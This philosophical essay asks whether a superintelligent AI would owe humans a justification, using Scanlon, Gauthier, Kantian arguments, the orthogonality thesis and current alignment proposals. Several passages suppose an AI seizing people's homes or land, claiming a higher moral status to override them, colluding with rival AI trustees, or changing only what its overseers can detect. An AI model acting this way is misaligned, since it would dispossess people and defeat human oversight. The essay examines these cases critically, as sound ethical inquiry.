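| 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

Under Gauthier's bargain, humans get nothing once the AI no longer benefits from cooperating with them. By then, the AI also no longer has a reason to respect his proviso.

In every row of the table, Scanlon's theory requires the AI to leave people secure and with a say, because their objection to losing their homes doesn't depend on what they can produce. The AI owes more aid as helping becomes easier for it, until nobody who wants its help is still in serious need. If meeting every such need took 20 units, an AI that made 1,000 would owe 20 in aid, and one that made 2,000 would owe the same amount.

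## Whether humans stay within the scope of justification

Scanlon's test compares the objections of everyone to whom an agent must justify itself. Humans' objections to an AI taking their homes therefore count only if the AI must justify itself to humans. A sufficiently superior mind might see humans much as a farmer sees the rabbits in a field, to whom he doesn't justify himself before ploughing it.

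### Whom it is possible to wrong

For Scanlon, a being's standing depends on whether it makes sense to justify oneself to it. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he ties this to a capacity for *judgment-sensitive attitudes*. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, describes these as attitudes for which it makes sense to ask for or offer reasons, such as beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears. Someone afraid to cross a bridge can say why, and may stop being afraid when she learns that engineers have inspected it, but it would make no sense to ask her to justify being hungry.

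Animals have reasons too, in a way. A dog learns from experience which people are friendly and which are hostile, and acts accordingly. Elmore, using a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, says the dog cannot reflect on its reasons and judge whether they are good.

Scanlon thinks that causing an animal needless pain is wrong in the broad sense that there is a serious moral objection to it. But he thinks that someone who tortures a dog has not violated a duty owed to the dog. He admits that this can seem mistaken, because people feel guilty towards the animal itself. A contractualist who shares that feeling could let an imaginary trustee reject principles on the dog's behalf. Scanlon allows this extension of his theory but doesn't adopt it for animals.

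If humans fell outside the scope of justification, they would lose their own standing to object to principles, and agents who cared about them could make only limited objections. On Scanlon's view, a person who wants to relieve animals' suffering can reject a principle that would stop her from doing so, but not one that leaves other people free to ignore that suffering. Likewise, an AI that cared about humans could insist on being allowed to help them, but not that other AI systems give human suffering any weight.

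Ordinary human adults are clearly within the scope of justification. They can ask why someone has done something to them and assess the answer, and they don't lose this ability when a better reasoner exists. Other humans are less securely included. Scanlon includes infants because they will normally develop the capacity. He also includes people too severely disabled ever to develop it, on the ground that they are born to humans, which he thinks gives us a strong reason to let trustees speak for them. Matthew Talbert, whom Elmore follows here, objects that this favours one species arbitrarily. An AI might add that it has no human relatives, so the reason doesn't apply to it. Parents could still reject a principle that let the AI disregard their children, but that objection would be the parents' own.

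In his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, Carruthers argues that people choosing rules without prior moral beliefs about animals won't agree to give them basic rights. A superior AI could make the same argument about humans, but it would have to explain why beings who can take part in choosing the rules should be treated like animals. Its best answer would be that the ability to reason comes in degrees, and that humans have it only to a low degree.

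### Whether status rises with ability

Allen Buchanan rejects that answer in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He was writing about people who might use genetic or cybernetic technology to improve their minds, but his argument applies to any superior reasoner. He treats personhood as a threshold. A being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account, and be held to account is a person, and being better at these things does not raise its moral status.

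If moral status kept rising with ability instead of depending on a threshold, an AI would rank above humans. But some humans would also rank above others, as in the graded scheme of rights that Carruthers rejects. The threshold explains why a brilliant judge and a much less intelligent defendant have the same basic rights.

Thomas Douglas describes a position between the two in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013, online 2011), which distinguishes strong from weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement affects moral status. Beyond a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but much greater ones might. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, compares weak thresholds to the placement test at a Spanish school. The school teaches everyone in the intermediate class the same material, although the students vary a good deal, but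 it also has an advanced class. Humans might likewise all have equal moral status, while an AI had a higher one.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who discusses the basis of human inviolability in *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement* (2009), holds that inviolability comes in degrees. On this view, a being could rank above persons even if persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for others' benefit. According to Agar, McMahan's view explains why it could be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town. If killing one innocent person is permissible to save a million others, it might still be wrong to kill a being of higher status to save the same million.

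Agar thinks beings with a higher moral status than persons are probably possible. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning can improve without limit, so he finds it unlikely that ours is the highest status. He argues that nobody can say what the next status would require, because anyone who really understood a higher form of practical reasoning would already be capable of it, just as someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can produce the main steps of the proof. Agar therefore proposes that humans defer to sincere beings with better minds, in the same way that he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

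Agar grants that three cases are a small basis for an induction. The cases also differ in kind, since a cat, unlike a rock, can suffer, and a person, unlike a cat, can demand a justification. Better reasoning doesn't obviously add anything comparable. Agar can reply that humans wouldn't be able to recognise such an addition, but they would also fail to see one if it didn't exist.

Agar's comparison with mathematics is not very reassuring either. Mathematicians don't gain rights over their students by being correct about 0.999..., whereas an AI that announced its own higher status would be judging its own case. Agar's argument requires the AI to be sincere, and humans may have no way to check that. A sincere AI might even agree with Buchanan. Humans also have a stake in the answer, and their wish to keep the highest status is not evidence that they have it.

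### What a higher status would change

Humans would stay within Scanlon's scope even if the AI had a higher status, because they could still assess reasons. But the AI's status could make their objections count for less. Suppose a household's objection to losing its electricity has a strength of 100, and the AI's objection to waiting for power has a strength of 1. The household can reject a principle that lets the AI take the electricity. If the AI's reasons count 200 times as much as similar human reasons, its objection rises to 200 and the household can no longer reject the principle. The AI would still owe humans a justification, but it could nearly always provide one.

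Contractualists would want to say that humans can reasonably reject this weighting. But they can't use Scanlon's test to prove this to an AI that denies that similar reasons count equally, because equal weight is a premise of the test. Humans therefore need Buchanan's threshold, or something like it, to protect the weight of their objections as well as their right to make them.

Agar expects the practical difference to be large. People generally accept that it is wrong to kill one person in medical research to benefit others, however great the benefit. Agar considers whether this is because persons are capable of practical reason or because they have the highest status of anyone involved. Only the first would still be true after an AI outranked them. He prefers the second explanation because it fits other cases in which a higher being may use a lower one, such as when people feed carrots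 to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to treat human diseases.

But the first explanation fits these examples equally well, since neither carrots nor monkeys can assess justifications, which is the capacity it says protects persons. To support his explanation, Agar would need a case in which it was permissible to sacrifice beings who could reason because someone else reasoned better. Most people now regard the human cases that come to mind, such as the colonial treatment of supposedly inferior peoples, as terrible wrongs.

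If Agar is right, humans can't expect much in return for being used. Monkeys used in research on Parkinson's disease don't receive the treatments it produces. He concludes that humans could not complain about sacrifices a higher being was entitled to impose, but could complain about the decision to create it. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas accepts that a higher status may be possible and disputes only that creating such beings would be wrong. In a 2013 article, he suggests that it could become permissible to harm ordinary humans in more cases without making the overall distribution of protection worse, once the new beings are counted. But this argument concerns the whole population, and each human could still object to a principle that allowed AI developers to lower her own protection without her consent.

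Even an AI that accepted humans as persons might not see why it should respect them. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome*, Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016) observe that people would expect rational beings from another planet to have the same prudential and ethical reasons for mutual respect that humans have. They doubt that it is safe to expect this of artificial persons, whose nature might be too different from ours for them to live peacefully with humans. The title recalls Shylock's appeal in *The Merchant of Venice* to the fact that Jews, like Christians, bleed when pricked. An AI with backups can't be moved by that likeness. Scanlon's test doesn't require the likeness, because a human's reason to avoid injury counts even if the AI has no such reason itself. But the AI must understand what the injury means to the human, which may be harder without a similar life.

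### Options outside human concepts

Humans would also struggle to understand the agent. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans could never have thought of and that fit their concepts badly at best. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines humans devoted to serving ants and asks whether the ants could give them sensible instructions. The same mismatch in concepts would hinder any justification the humans offered the ants.

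In one of his stories, the humans may inform the ants but not act for them. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so a fungus destroys the colonies. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse. Giving the humans more freedom is also dangerous. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters start to farm them, release them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could never learn why the attacks had increased.

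Comparing humans to ants prejudges the question for a contractualist, because humans can assess reasons and ants can't. Language also lets humans learn ideas that nobody had a century earlier. Conitzer considers whether humans could follow a superintelligent AI's reasoning with enough study and help. He doubts that anyone can be confident that they could, and notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a hundred years after its initial development. Humans might therefore be able to follow some of an AI's reasons but not others.

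### Being justifiable to someone who can't follow

A principle can be justifiable to a person who never hears the justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of a power plant that will later leak radiation. Its builders can't discuss the plant with people who haven't been born, but they can ask whether those people could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Talbert makes the related point that Scanlon's test treats living adults as their own trustees, because it depends on what they could reject if they were sufficiently thoughtful.

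On this reading, an AI could satisfy Scanlon's test without explaining anything, provided it correctly identified the principles that humans could not reasonably reject. But it would have to be careful about how far it idealised those humans. A more thoughtful version of a farmer would still want to keep his farm, but a version who understood everything the AI does might want something else entirely. Conitzer questions whether it even makes sense to ask what ants would want if they could understand physics, because they would have to be different creatures. The AI has to consider only reasons that the actual farmer has, because it could justify almost anything to a sufficiently idealised version of him.

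Another reading requires people to be able to follow the justification. This fits the ideal of mutual recognition better, because respecting someone as a reasoner seems to involve giving her reasons. But it would be far too strict if it applied to every detail. Patients consent to anaesthetics without knowing how they work, though they need to know what the drug will do to them, what could go wrong and what would happen without it.

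The two readings differ less than they seem to. People have reason to want to know how others are affecting their lives, so they can reject a principle that lets the AI keep silent when it could explain. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, quoted in the Stanford entry, argues that everyone has reason to object if officials hide important information because they consider the public incompetent to respond to it. People can therefore be owed a justification they are unable to follow, but when they could follow it, the AI also owes them an explanation as part of treating them justifiably.

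The AI's obligations then depend on which part of its plan humans can't understand. It might cure a disease by a method that no human could understand, and still be able to tell people that they will recover and that one patient in a thousand will go deaf. They can use that information to decide whether to be treated. The sick could reasonably reject a rule that limited the AI to methods humans understood, because it would leave many of them to die, like the ants whose helpers could not use an antifungal. They would still have to trust the AI's figures, but they could check them against what happened to the first patients.

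The case is different when humans can't understand the effects themselves. An AI might want to alter people's brains to give them a kind of experience for which no human has a concept. It could not tell them what they would be agreeing to, and it couldn't rely on generic reasons either, because nobody would know what people in that position had reason to want. The AI should then leave people as they are. They would miss a benefit they can't imagine, but the change could take away things they already know they value.

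Restraint is not always the cautious choice, however. The AI might foresee a catastrophe that humans could not conceive of, and it might be able to prevent it only by changing their lives in ways it could not explain. Humans could not then compare the AI's intervention with its doing nothing, so someone else would have to do so for them.

### Trustees and guardians

Conitzer's last story shows how such a trustee might work. The humans set up a council to determine what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members can't ask the ants, so they interpret the ants' behaviour and argue about methods. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to see other colonies develop at accelerated speed, so engineers build a spaceship. Conitzer thinks the council might eventually give up guessing and maximise the ants' pleasure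 minus their pain, in which case it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

If a trustee for humans considered only their pain and pleasure, it would treat them as Scanlon's imagined trustee treats animals, and would overlook their reasons for wanting to choose their own work or raise their children as they think best. Humans still have those reasons when they can't understand a particular decision. A trustee that took those reasons into account would therefore have to object to being given more power than its task required.

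Finding a suitable trustee would also be difficult. Perhaps only another advanced AI could understand the options, and it might share interests with the AI proposing them. Humans could ask several rival systems to examine a proposal independently and refuse it if the systems disagreed, but this would fail if the rivals colluded. The trustee might need humans' help too. Conitzer considers an AI that knows far more science than people do but does not know what it is like to be human. Such an AI would have to keep asking people about their lives, which would give people some part in the decisions made for them.

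Whether trusteeship preserves humans' standing depends on how much they still decide. A person who hires a lawyer to read a contract she can't understand is still a party to it, because she chooses the lawyer, says what she wants from the deal and can dismiss him. A ward's guardian may be kind and competent, but he has authority over her whether she wants him or not. Humans would remain more like clients if they chose the trustee, limited it to matters they couldn't follow and could replace it. If they couldn't tell a loyal trustee from a disloyal one, they would have little basis for choosing or replacing it, and would be closer to wards even with a formal right of dismissal.

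Wards still have standing under Scanlon's theory, since their guardian must act on principles that they, or a trustee for them, could not reasonably reject. But making all humans wards would violate such a principle. People would still understand most of what they care about, and they could reasonably reject an arrangement that took decisions about those things away from them because there were a few other decisions they couldn't follow. The arrangement would be harder to reject if nearly everything that affected their lives came to depend on matters they couldn't understand. An AI that deliberately made the world that complicated, when it could have kept it intelligible, would have wronged them even before a guardian took over.

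An AI might also look after humans because it was fond of them, without believing that it owed them anything. Scanlon imagines a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney for you. He would do this to someone just like you, so you are safe with him only because "he happens to like you". Elmore compares this to the way people love their dogs but feed them meat from pigs, which may be just as intelligent. An AI might likewise take good care of the humans it was fond of and treat humans it had never met the way people treat pigs.

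## What reason a powerful agent would have to justify itself to humans

People who depend on an AI's fondness for them are safe only while the fondness lasts. They would be safer if the AI cared whether it could justify its conduct to them. Scanlon thinks everyone has a reason to care about this, but he doesn't claim that everyone recognizes it. Kant's followers go further and try to show that an agent who mistreats others contradicts itself.

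### Why justifiability matters

In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), Scanlon says that anyone who tries to explain why people should be moral faces a dilemma. "Because it would be wrong not to" is circular, while "because honesty will make you rich" gives a reason but sounds like a bribe. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that people act unjustly only if their souls are disordered, and that nothing in life matters more than a healthy soul. Scanlon admits that this may not be very convincing, but he thinks it is the right kind of answer because it neither assumes morality nor offers an unrelated reward.

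By this standard, Gauthier's answer looks like a bribe, because an AI that keeps its agreements to avoid losing partners is honest for the benefits. Gauthier could accept that description, since he wanted to justify morality to people who don't already care about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, contractarians treat the wish to justify oneself as strategic, because it helps get others to cooperate, while contractualists think moral agents value justifying themselves for its own sake. An AI that had no use for human cooperation would have no strategic reason to justify itself to humans.

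Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, compares morality with more ordinary demands to explain what Scanlon is looking for. People should floss because gum disease is bad for them, and they should follow the rules of grammar because they want others to understand them. It is harder to say what a person loses by acting wrongly. When Scanlon read Peter Singer's article on famine, he thought about how much good he could do. He also had what seemed a separate thought, that it would be wrong not to help when helping would cost him so little. He explains this thought by appealing to the value of living with others on terms that take everyone's reasons into account. Someone who acts wrongly gives up that relation with the people he wrongs.

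Scanlon adds that people have to accept moral standards as limits on what they can demand of others, as well as on what they do themselves. He thinks the question "Why be moral?" is misleading because it asks only why people should comply with those standards themselves. Complaints that a moral theory is too demanding are similarly one-sided, because they focus on what well-off people must sacrifice and leave out the people who would have to accept their fate if nobody made those sacrifices. Asking only why an AI should give up land for the sake of humans makes the same mistake. The humans would also need a good reason to accept losing the land, and "the AI can use it better" isn't one, though a powerful AI might not need their acceptance.

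Scanlon also has to explain why moral reasons should take priority over an agent's other aims. Part of his answer in *What We Owe to Each Other* is that moral principles already take those aims into account. The Rescue Principle, for instance, requires only moderate sacrifices, which leaves people room for their own projects. He also argues that many of the things people value most already involve respect for others. Friendship is one example, since being willing to steal a kidney for you doesn't make someone a better friend.

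Scanlon's reply that morality already leaves room for projects applies to an AI as well as to a person, but his point about friendship may not. An AI that values only making paperclips doesn't have to respect anybody to make them, so nothing in its goal will lead it towards what it owes people. Humans often find that being a good parent or colleague already requires them to treat others decently, whereas this AI would have to set aside its only goal to do so.

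### The agent who does not see the reason

An *amoralist* is someone who understands moral claims but doesn't see why they should affect what he does. In 1982, Scanlon wrote that he found it "entirely intelligible" that a moral requirement might apply to someone whose desires and interests gave him no reason to comply. Hieronymi points out that many twentieth-century philosophers assumed instead that a moral demand must connect to something in the psychology of the person it applies to. Scanlon thought a moral theory should explain the reasons morality gives to people who care about it, and he left open whether it gives the amoralist reasons too.

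Scanlon's later work supports the view that a powerful agent would have a reason to justify itself to humans even if it had no desire to. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Being Realistic About Reasons* describes his view that some truths about reasons are independent of us and can't be reduced to facts of any other kind. On this view, a good swimmer has a reason to save a drowning child even if he has no wish to help. Similarly, an AI could have a reason to leave people's homes alone even if it failed to recognize that reason.

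In the 1998 book, Scanlon calls people irrational only when their attitudes conflict with their own judgements, so failing to see a reason does not make an agent irrational. An AI that took a farm after concluding it ought to leave it alone would be irrational. But an AI might agree that the farmers could reasonably reject its plan and not see that as a reason against it. Scanlon would say that this AI was missing something important, and that this failure limited the relations anyone could have with it, but he would not accuse it of contradicting itself.

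In the *Gorgias*, Callicles says that the best life would be one in which he could persuade people to do whatever he wanted, without regard to justice. A sufficiently persuasive AI might be able to live that way. Scanlon doesn't think a philosopher has to convert Callicles, because people do philosophy mainly to decide what to believe themselves. They should ask why an opponent disagrees and whether his reasons are any good. If a superintelligence denied that it owed humans anything only because its training had left it wanting nothing but paperclips, its denial would be no evidence about what it owed, however intelligent it was. Humans would then have good reason to go on believing that it owed them something, but this wouldn't stop it from taking their homes.

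### The Kantian argument

Kantians think they can show that the AI is making a mistake by its own standards. Risse sketches their argument and applies it to a superintelligence. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The AI regards some of its goals as worth pursuing.
2. Nothing is worth pursuing unless a rational being chooses it, so the AI's goals get their worth from its own choice.
3. The AI must therefore value its capacity to choose goals.
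4. Humans have the same capacity.
5. Anyone who values this capacity in herself must value it in others.
6. The AI is therefore inconsistent if it destroys or deceives humans to achieve its goals.

If the argument worked, the AI would have a reason to justify itself to humans even if they had no bargaining power and it had no sympathy for them. But several steps are open to doubt. A chess program pursues checkmate without regarding checkmate as worthwhile, so step 1 doesn't apply to it. An AI might reject step 2 because it believes that paperclips are valuable whether or not anyone chooses them, which would be odd but not contradictory. Step 3 assumes that whatever gives other things their value must be valuable itself, but a signature can turn a slip of paper into a cheque for a thousand dollars even though the signature alone is worth nothing.

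Even if the AI accepts all this, it can resist step 5. It values its own capacity to choose, and consistency requires it to admit that humans have the same reason to value theirs. It doesn't follow that the AI must value the humans' capacity too. A chess player who wants to win knows that her opponent has just as much reason to want to win, but she doesn't have to want him to. The philosopher Allan Gibbard made a similar objection to Christine Korsgaard, probably the best-known modern defender of the Kantian argument. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites Gibbard's example of a Caligula who wants to fill the world with suffering and is perfectly coherent. This Caligula could value his own capacity to choose and still be glad to destroy everyone else's.

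In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that nobody has purely private reasons. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that a language can't be private to one speaker. Words have meanings that other people can grasp, and she thinks reasons are shareable in the same way. In one example, a student comes to a teacher's office and asks to talk. The teacher has a letter to finish, so they look for another time. They let both sets of needs count in a decision they make together, instead of each treating the other's needs as merely a fact about him. On Korsgaard's view, an AI that hears a farmer's plea as words instead of noise has already begun to acknowledge his reasons.

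Korsgaard seems to overestimate what understanding someone's reasons commits an agent to. A good chess player knows why her opponent moved his bishop and uses that knowledge to beat him. An AI might likewise understand farmers' reasons well enough to predict everything they will do, and use its predictions to take their land. Korsgaard can answer that the AI would then be treating their reasons as facts about their behaviour and not as reasons. That is true, but it shows only that the AI hasn't entered the kind of conversation the teacher and student are having. Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that the AI must join in, since a shared language only makes it able to.

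Scanlon is also unconvinced by Kant's attempt to derive morality from rational agency. He thinks people find Kant's theory attractive because they like the way of life it describes, in which everyone treats everyone else as an end. If so, Kantians rely on the same thing Scanlon does, the appeal of living with others on certain terms. An amoralist who doesn't feel that appeal can reject both theories without contradicting himself.

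Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* mentions another argument from consistency, made by Alan Gewirth in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argues that because agents need freedom and well-being to achieve anything, each must claim a right to them and therefore grant the same right to every other agent. The inference is plausible for people, who rely on others to leave them alone. But an AI strong enough to make others leave it alone wouldn't have to think they owed it this, so consistency wouldn't require it to grant them the same right.

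### Why intelligence might not bring morality

If no argument from consistency works, an AI could be extremely intelligent and still indifferent to people. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version, which excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an AI that aimed to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he means efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations.

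Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need too much computing power to exist. AIXI would pursue any goal its designers could turn into a reward signal. Armstrong then imagines asking an agent like this to design a more practical AI with the same goal. If it could succeed, a practical AI with that goal is possible in the real world.

For the AI systems that people might actually build, he uses the example of an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to a much less capable AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The lesser AI asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then chooses the one that produces the most paperclips. Together, the two systems make up a superintelligence with that same goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to say that nobody could build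 an Oracle, or that it would stop giving accurate answers when the lesser AI asked.

Some people expect all superintelligent systems to converge on the same moral goals, whatever their makers wanted. Armstrong replies that makers with other goals would try to prevent this, so convergence would require them to fail even if they saw the problem coming. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started to feed the hungry.

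The argument shows that an intelligent and indifferent AI is probably possible, but not how likely one is. Armstrong says he has only made the thesis more probable for the systems people could build, not proved it. He also makes his task easier by defining intelligence as efficiency, since an agent can be efficient without ever asking whether its goals are worth having. Dung discusses an objection of this kind by Müller and Cannon in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* They argue that even humans can reconsider whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, so a superintelligence presumably could too.

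But an AI that was very good at moral reasoning might still not act on its conclusions. It could explain correctly why it shouldn't take the farmers' land and then take it anyway. Müller and Cannon's point undermines the orthogonality thesis only if agents who reach moral conclusions tend to change their goals to match.

### Could an AI reason its way to ethics?

Petersen thinks a superintelligence might justify itself to humans because of how it would have to acquire its goals. Programmers couldn't specify a complicated goal completely in advance. An AI that wants to maximise paperclips has to know whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, and whether something is still a paperclip once all the paper and everyone who might have used it have been turned into clips. It would have to learn the answers, but Petersen points out that if it checks its goal against some deeper aim,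 that aim was its real goal all along, and if it checks the goal against nothing, any change it makes is arbitrary.

Petersen's solution is that the AI can aim for coherence by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. He thinks this standard is definite enough to guide the AI's reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. Sharon Street imagines a woman called Hortense who never cares about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. To save money on anaesthetic, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes this to show that an agent who doesn't share her future self's concerns is in conflict with herself.

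An AI that can copy and rewrite itself may find no clear difference between its future self and a descendant with the same goals, so it has reason to cooperate with both. Petersen then applies the argument to the AI's past. The AI is its designers' successor in much the same way, so their intentions help determine what its goal really is. Since they wanted paperclips for holding paper, it should make useful ones. The designers' goals are also connected with other people's goals, and Petersen thinks the AI will find no sharp lines between them. It will therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which he thinks plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

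Petersen's argument is fairly convincing for the designers, because what they meant by "paperclip" is good evidence of what they wanted the AI to do. Extending it to everyone else is harder, because an AI could distinguish its designers' goals from a stranger's without finding a sharp line between them, just as we distinguish noon from midnight although no exact moment separates day from night. It could also make its goals coherent by ignoring human goals that conflict with them. As Petersen expected, developers today train goals into AI systems instead of writing them out in full, but training can change a system's goals without the system reasoning about what they should be.

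Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He makes an exception for an AI with a goal simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many clips as possible of an exact size, shape and alloy. His estimate is compatible with Armstrong's conclusion, since it allows that an AI may well be indifferent. An AI that was ethical in Petersen's sense would also not necessarily pass Scanlon's test. If it weighed everyone's goals together, it might demolish a family's house so that a million copies of itself could run slightly faster.

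### Having a reason and being moved by it

The orthogonality thesis, which concerns what an AI might want, implies that people can't count on an intelligent AI being moved by the reasons it has to treat them well. It doesn't imply that the AI has no such reasons. That conclusion also requires the premise that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve something the agent cares about, or would come to care about by reasoning soundly from its existing concerns. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a view of this kind. On his view, an AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to spare people who don't help it make them, so they can call it dangerous but not mistaken. On Scanlon's view, the AI does have a reason to spare them but ignores it.

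Another challenge to Scanlon doesn't rely on Williams. Suppose the AI has its own concept, a "p-reason", meaning anything that shows an action would produce more paperclips. It bases all its decisions on p-reasons and judges them accurately. It can then be true both that the AI has a reason to spare humans and that it has no p-reason to. Asking which concept it *should* use doesn't settle the matter, because "should" is a human concept and the AI can have a corresponding "p-should".

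Lau (2022) describes how Matti Eklund turns this possibility into a dilemma for philosophers who believe that reality itself favours some normative concepts over others. They argue in a circle if they use their own concepts to show that those concepts are the right ones, and they change the subject if they use anything else. Shamik Dasgupta goes further and claims there is no fact about which normative concepts are the right ones.

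If Dasgupta is right, the AI can still have a reason to justify itself to humans. But Scanlon could no longer say that the AI had overlooked something that ought to guide every well-informed agent, unless he meant "ought" only in the human sense. He may not need a stronger claim than that. He describes claims about reasons as the bedrock of moral theory, and then wonders whether he should call them "shifting sand". Dasgupta's claim doesn't favour the AI either, because if no set of concepts is the right one, a superintelligence that thinks in p-reasons hasn't discovered anything that should make humans give up their own concepts.

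### How far each theory's authority reaches

Each theory gives the AI a different reason, and needs it to be a different kind of agent before the reason will move it.

| Theory | Does the AI have a reason once humans can neither help nor harm it? | What the AI must be like to be moved |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's contractarianism | Only if treating humans well still benefits it in some other way | It pursues its own goals effectively |
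| Scanlon's contractualism | Yes | It cares whether it can justify itself to others |
| The Kantian argument | Yes, if all the steps hold | It gives up plans that it finds inconsistent |

Gauthier assumes the least about the AI. His reason applies to an agent with almost any goal, but only as long as the agent gains by keeping its agreements. Scanlon's reason applies whether or not the agent gains, but it can persuade only an agent that already sees some point in living with others on terms they could accept.

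The Kantian argument seems to avoid both limits, since it would apply however weak humans became and would require only that the AI be consistent. But besides the problem with step 5, an AI that noticed the contradiction could remove it without sparing anyone. It could give up step 1 by no longer thinking of paperclips as worthwhile, and still go on making them.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, no moral theory can show that every possible agent both has obligations to humans and will be motivated to meet them. A highly capable AI could have no goal that sparing humans would serve. A theory that bases reasons on an agent's goals implies that this AI has no obligation to spare them. Other theories can imply that it has one, but can't guarantee that it will care. Theorists can establish both obligation and motivation only for particular kinds of agent, such as those that already care about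 other people's reasons.

The two theories might apply one after the other. While an AI still needs humans, Gauthier's argument gives it a reason to become trustworthy, perhaps by changing its own goals. If it came to care about justifying itself to humans, Scanlon's reasons would continue to motivate it after it no longer needed their cooperation. But self-interest would lead the AI to make only the changes humans insisted on and could detect. They might settle for an AI that wanted to keep them alive and comfortable, which is less than it would owe them under Scanlon's theory.

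Developers could also try to train this concern into an AI before it has any power to bargain with. Most people, developers included, care to some extent whether they can justify what they do. Anyone a powerful AI might endanger could reasonably reject a principle that let a company build it without trying to make it responsive to their claims. So the developers would owe them that effort even if the AI turned out to be an amoralist.

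## Contractualist and contractarian reasoning in present AI systems

Several research groups have proposed building AI systems that act on terms the affected people would accept. They mostly had everyday decisions in mind, such as whether an assistant may open a colleague's file.

### Standards that people could agree on

Developers usually train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences. They collect people's choices between possible answers, treat those choices as evidence of a single quantity that people want more of, and train the system to produce it. When people disagree, developers typically combine their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this approach hides disputes about values and confuses what someone prefers overall with what she thinks a particular norm requires. A user might prefer an assistant that flatters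 her, for example, and still judge that a good assistant wouldn't. They propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with different roles, each following norms agreed for its role, instead of one powerful system that serves humanity as a whole. This makes agreement easier because people can decide what a tutor or a medical assistant should do without having to agree on everything else. But the proposal doesn't address an agent powerful enough to choose its own role.

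Some developers already publish standards for their models. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals*, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls for honesty "substantially higher" than people typically expect of one another. This standard is useful for people who can't detect a machine's lies, but publishing it doesn't show that they have agreed to it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes judging AI constitutions partly by Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone over whom it has authority. For a very powerful AI, that would presumably include people who had never used it.

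### Approximating a bargain

An AI can't gather everyone affected each time it makes a decision. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI should estimate what those people would agree to, and use less demanding methods when a full simulation isn't worth the effort. Although they call this contractualism, their ideal contract is closer to Gauthier's than to Scanlon's. Self-interested parties agree to it, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. A footnote mentions Scanlon's test as another possible ideal.

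The AI can save effort by simulating a negotiation or reusing the results of an earlier one, and by settling many cases at once.

| | Settling one case | Settling how much each person's welfare counts | Settling a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real negotiation | The people affected talk it over | Health bodies negotiate how to share scarce resources | A legislature debates a law |
| Simulated negotiation | The AI models what each person would say | The AI works out how much weight an act implies for each person | The AI asks what would happen if everyone did the same |
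| Reusing earlier results | The AI follows a similar past case | The AI applies standard weights | The AI follows an existing rule |

The methods that need less computation sometimes give the wrong answer, and an AI that knows what a rule is for can notice when this happens. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and is happy for it to go on late. Levine and colleagues think an AI that knew this would be justified in allowing an exception.

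They measure the value of an arrangement by multiplying together what each affected party gains from it, compared with not cooperating. The AI should choose the method with the highest expected value after subtracting the method's own costs:

expected value of a method = expected product of the parties' gains − cost of using the method

Suppose a researcher asks an AI to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. If opening it would benefit the colleague by 4 units and the researcher by 3, the product of their gains is 12. Applying a rule against opening other people's files takes 1 unit of effort and produces no gain, for a total of −1. Simulating the negotiation takes 5 units of effort but shows that the colleague would agree, for a total of 12 − 5 = 7. If only the researcher stood to gain, the AI would leave the file alone under both methods, and the rule would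 be better because it takes less effort.

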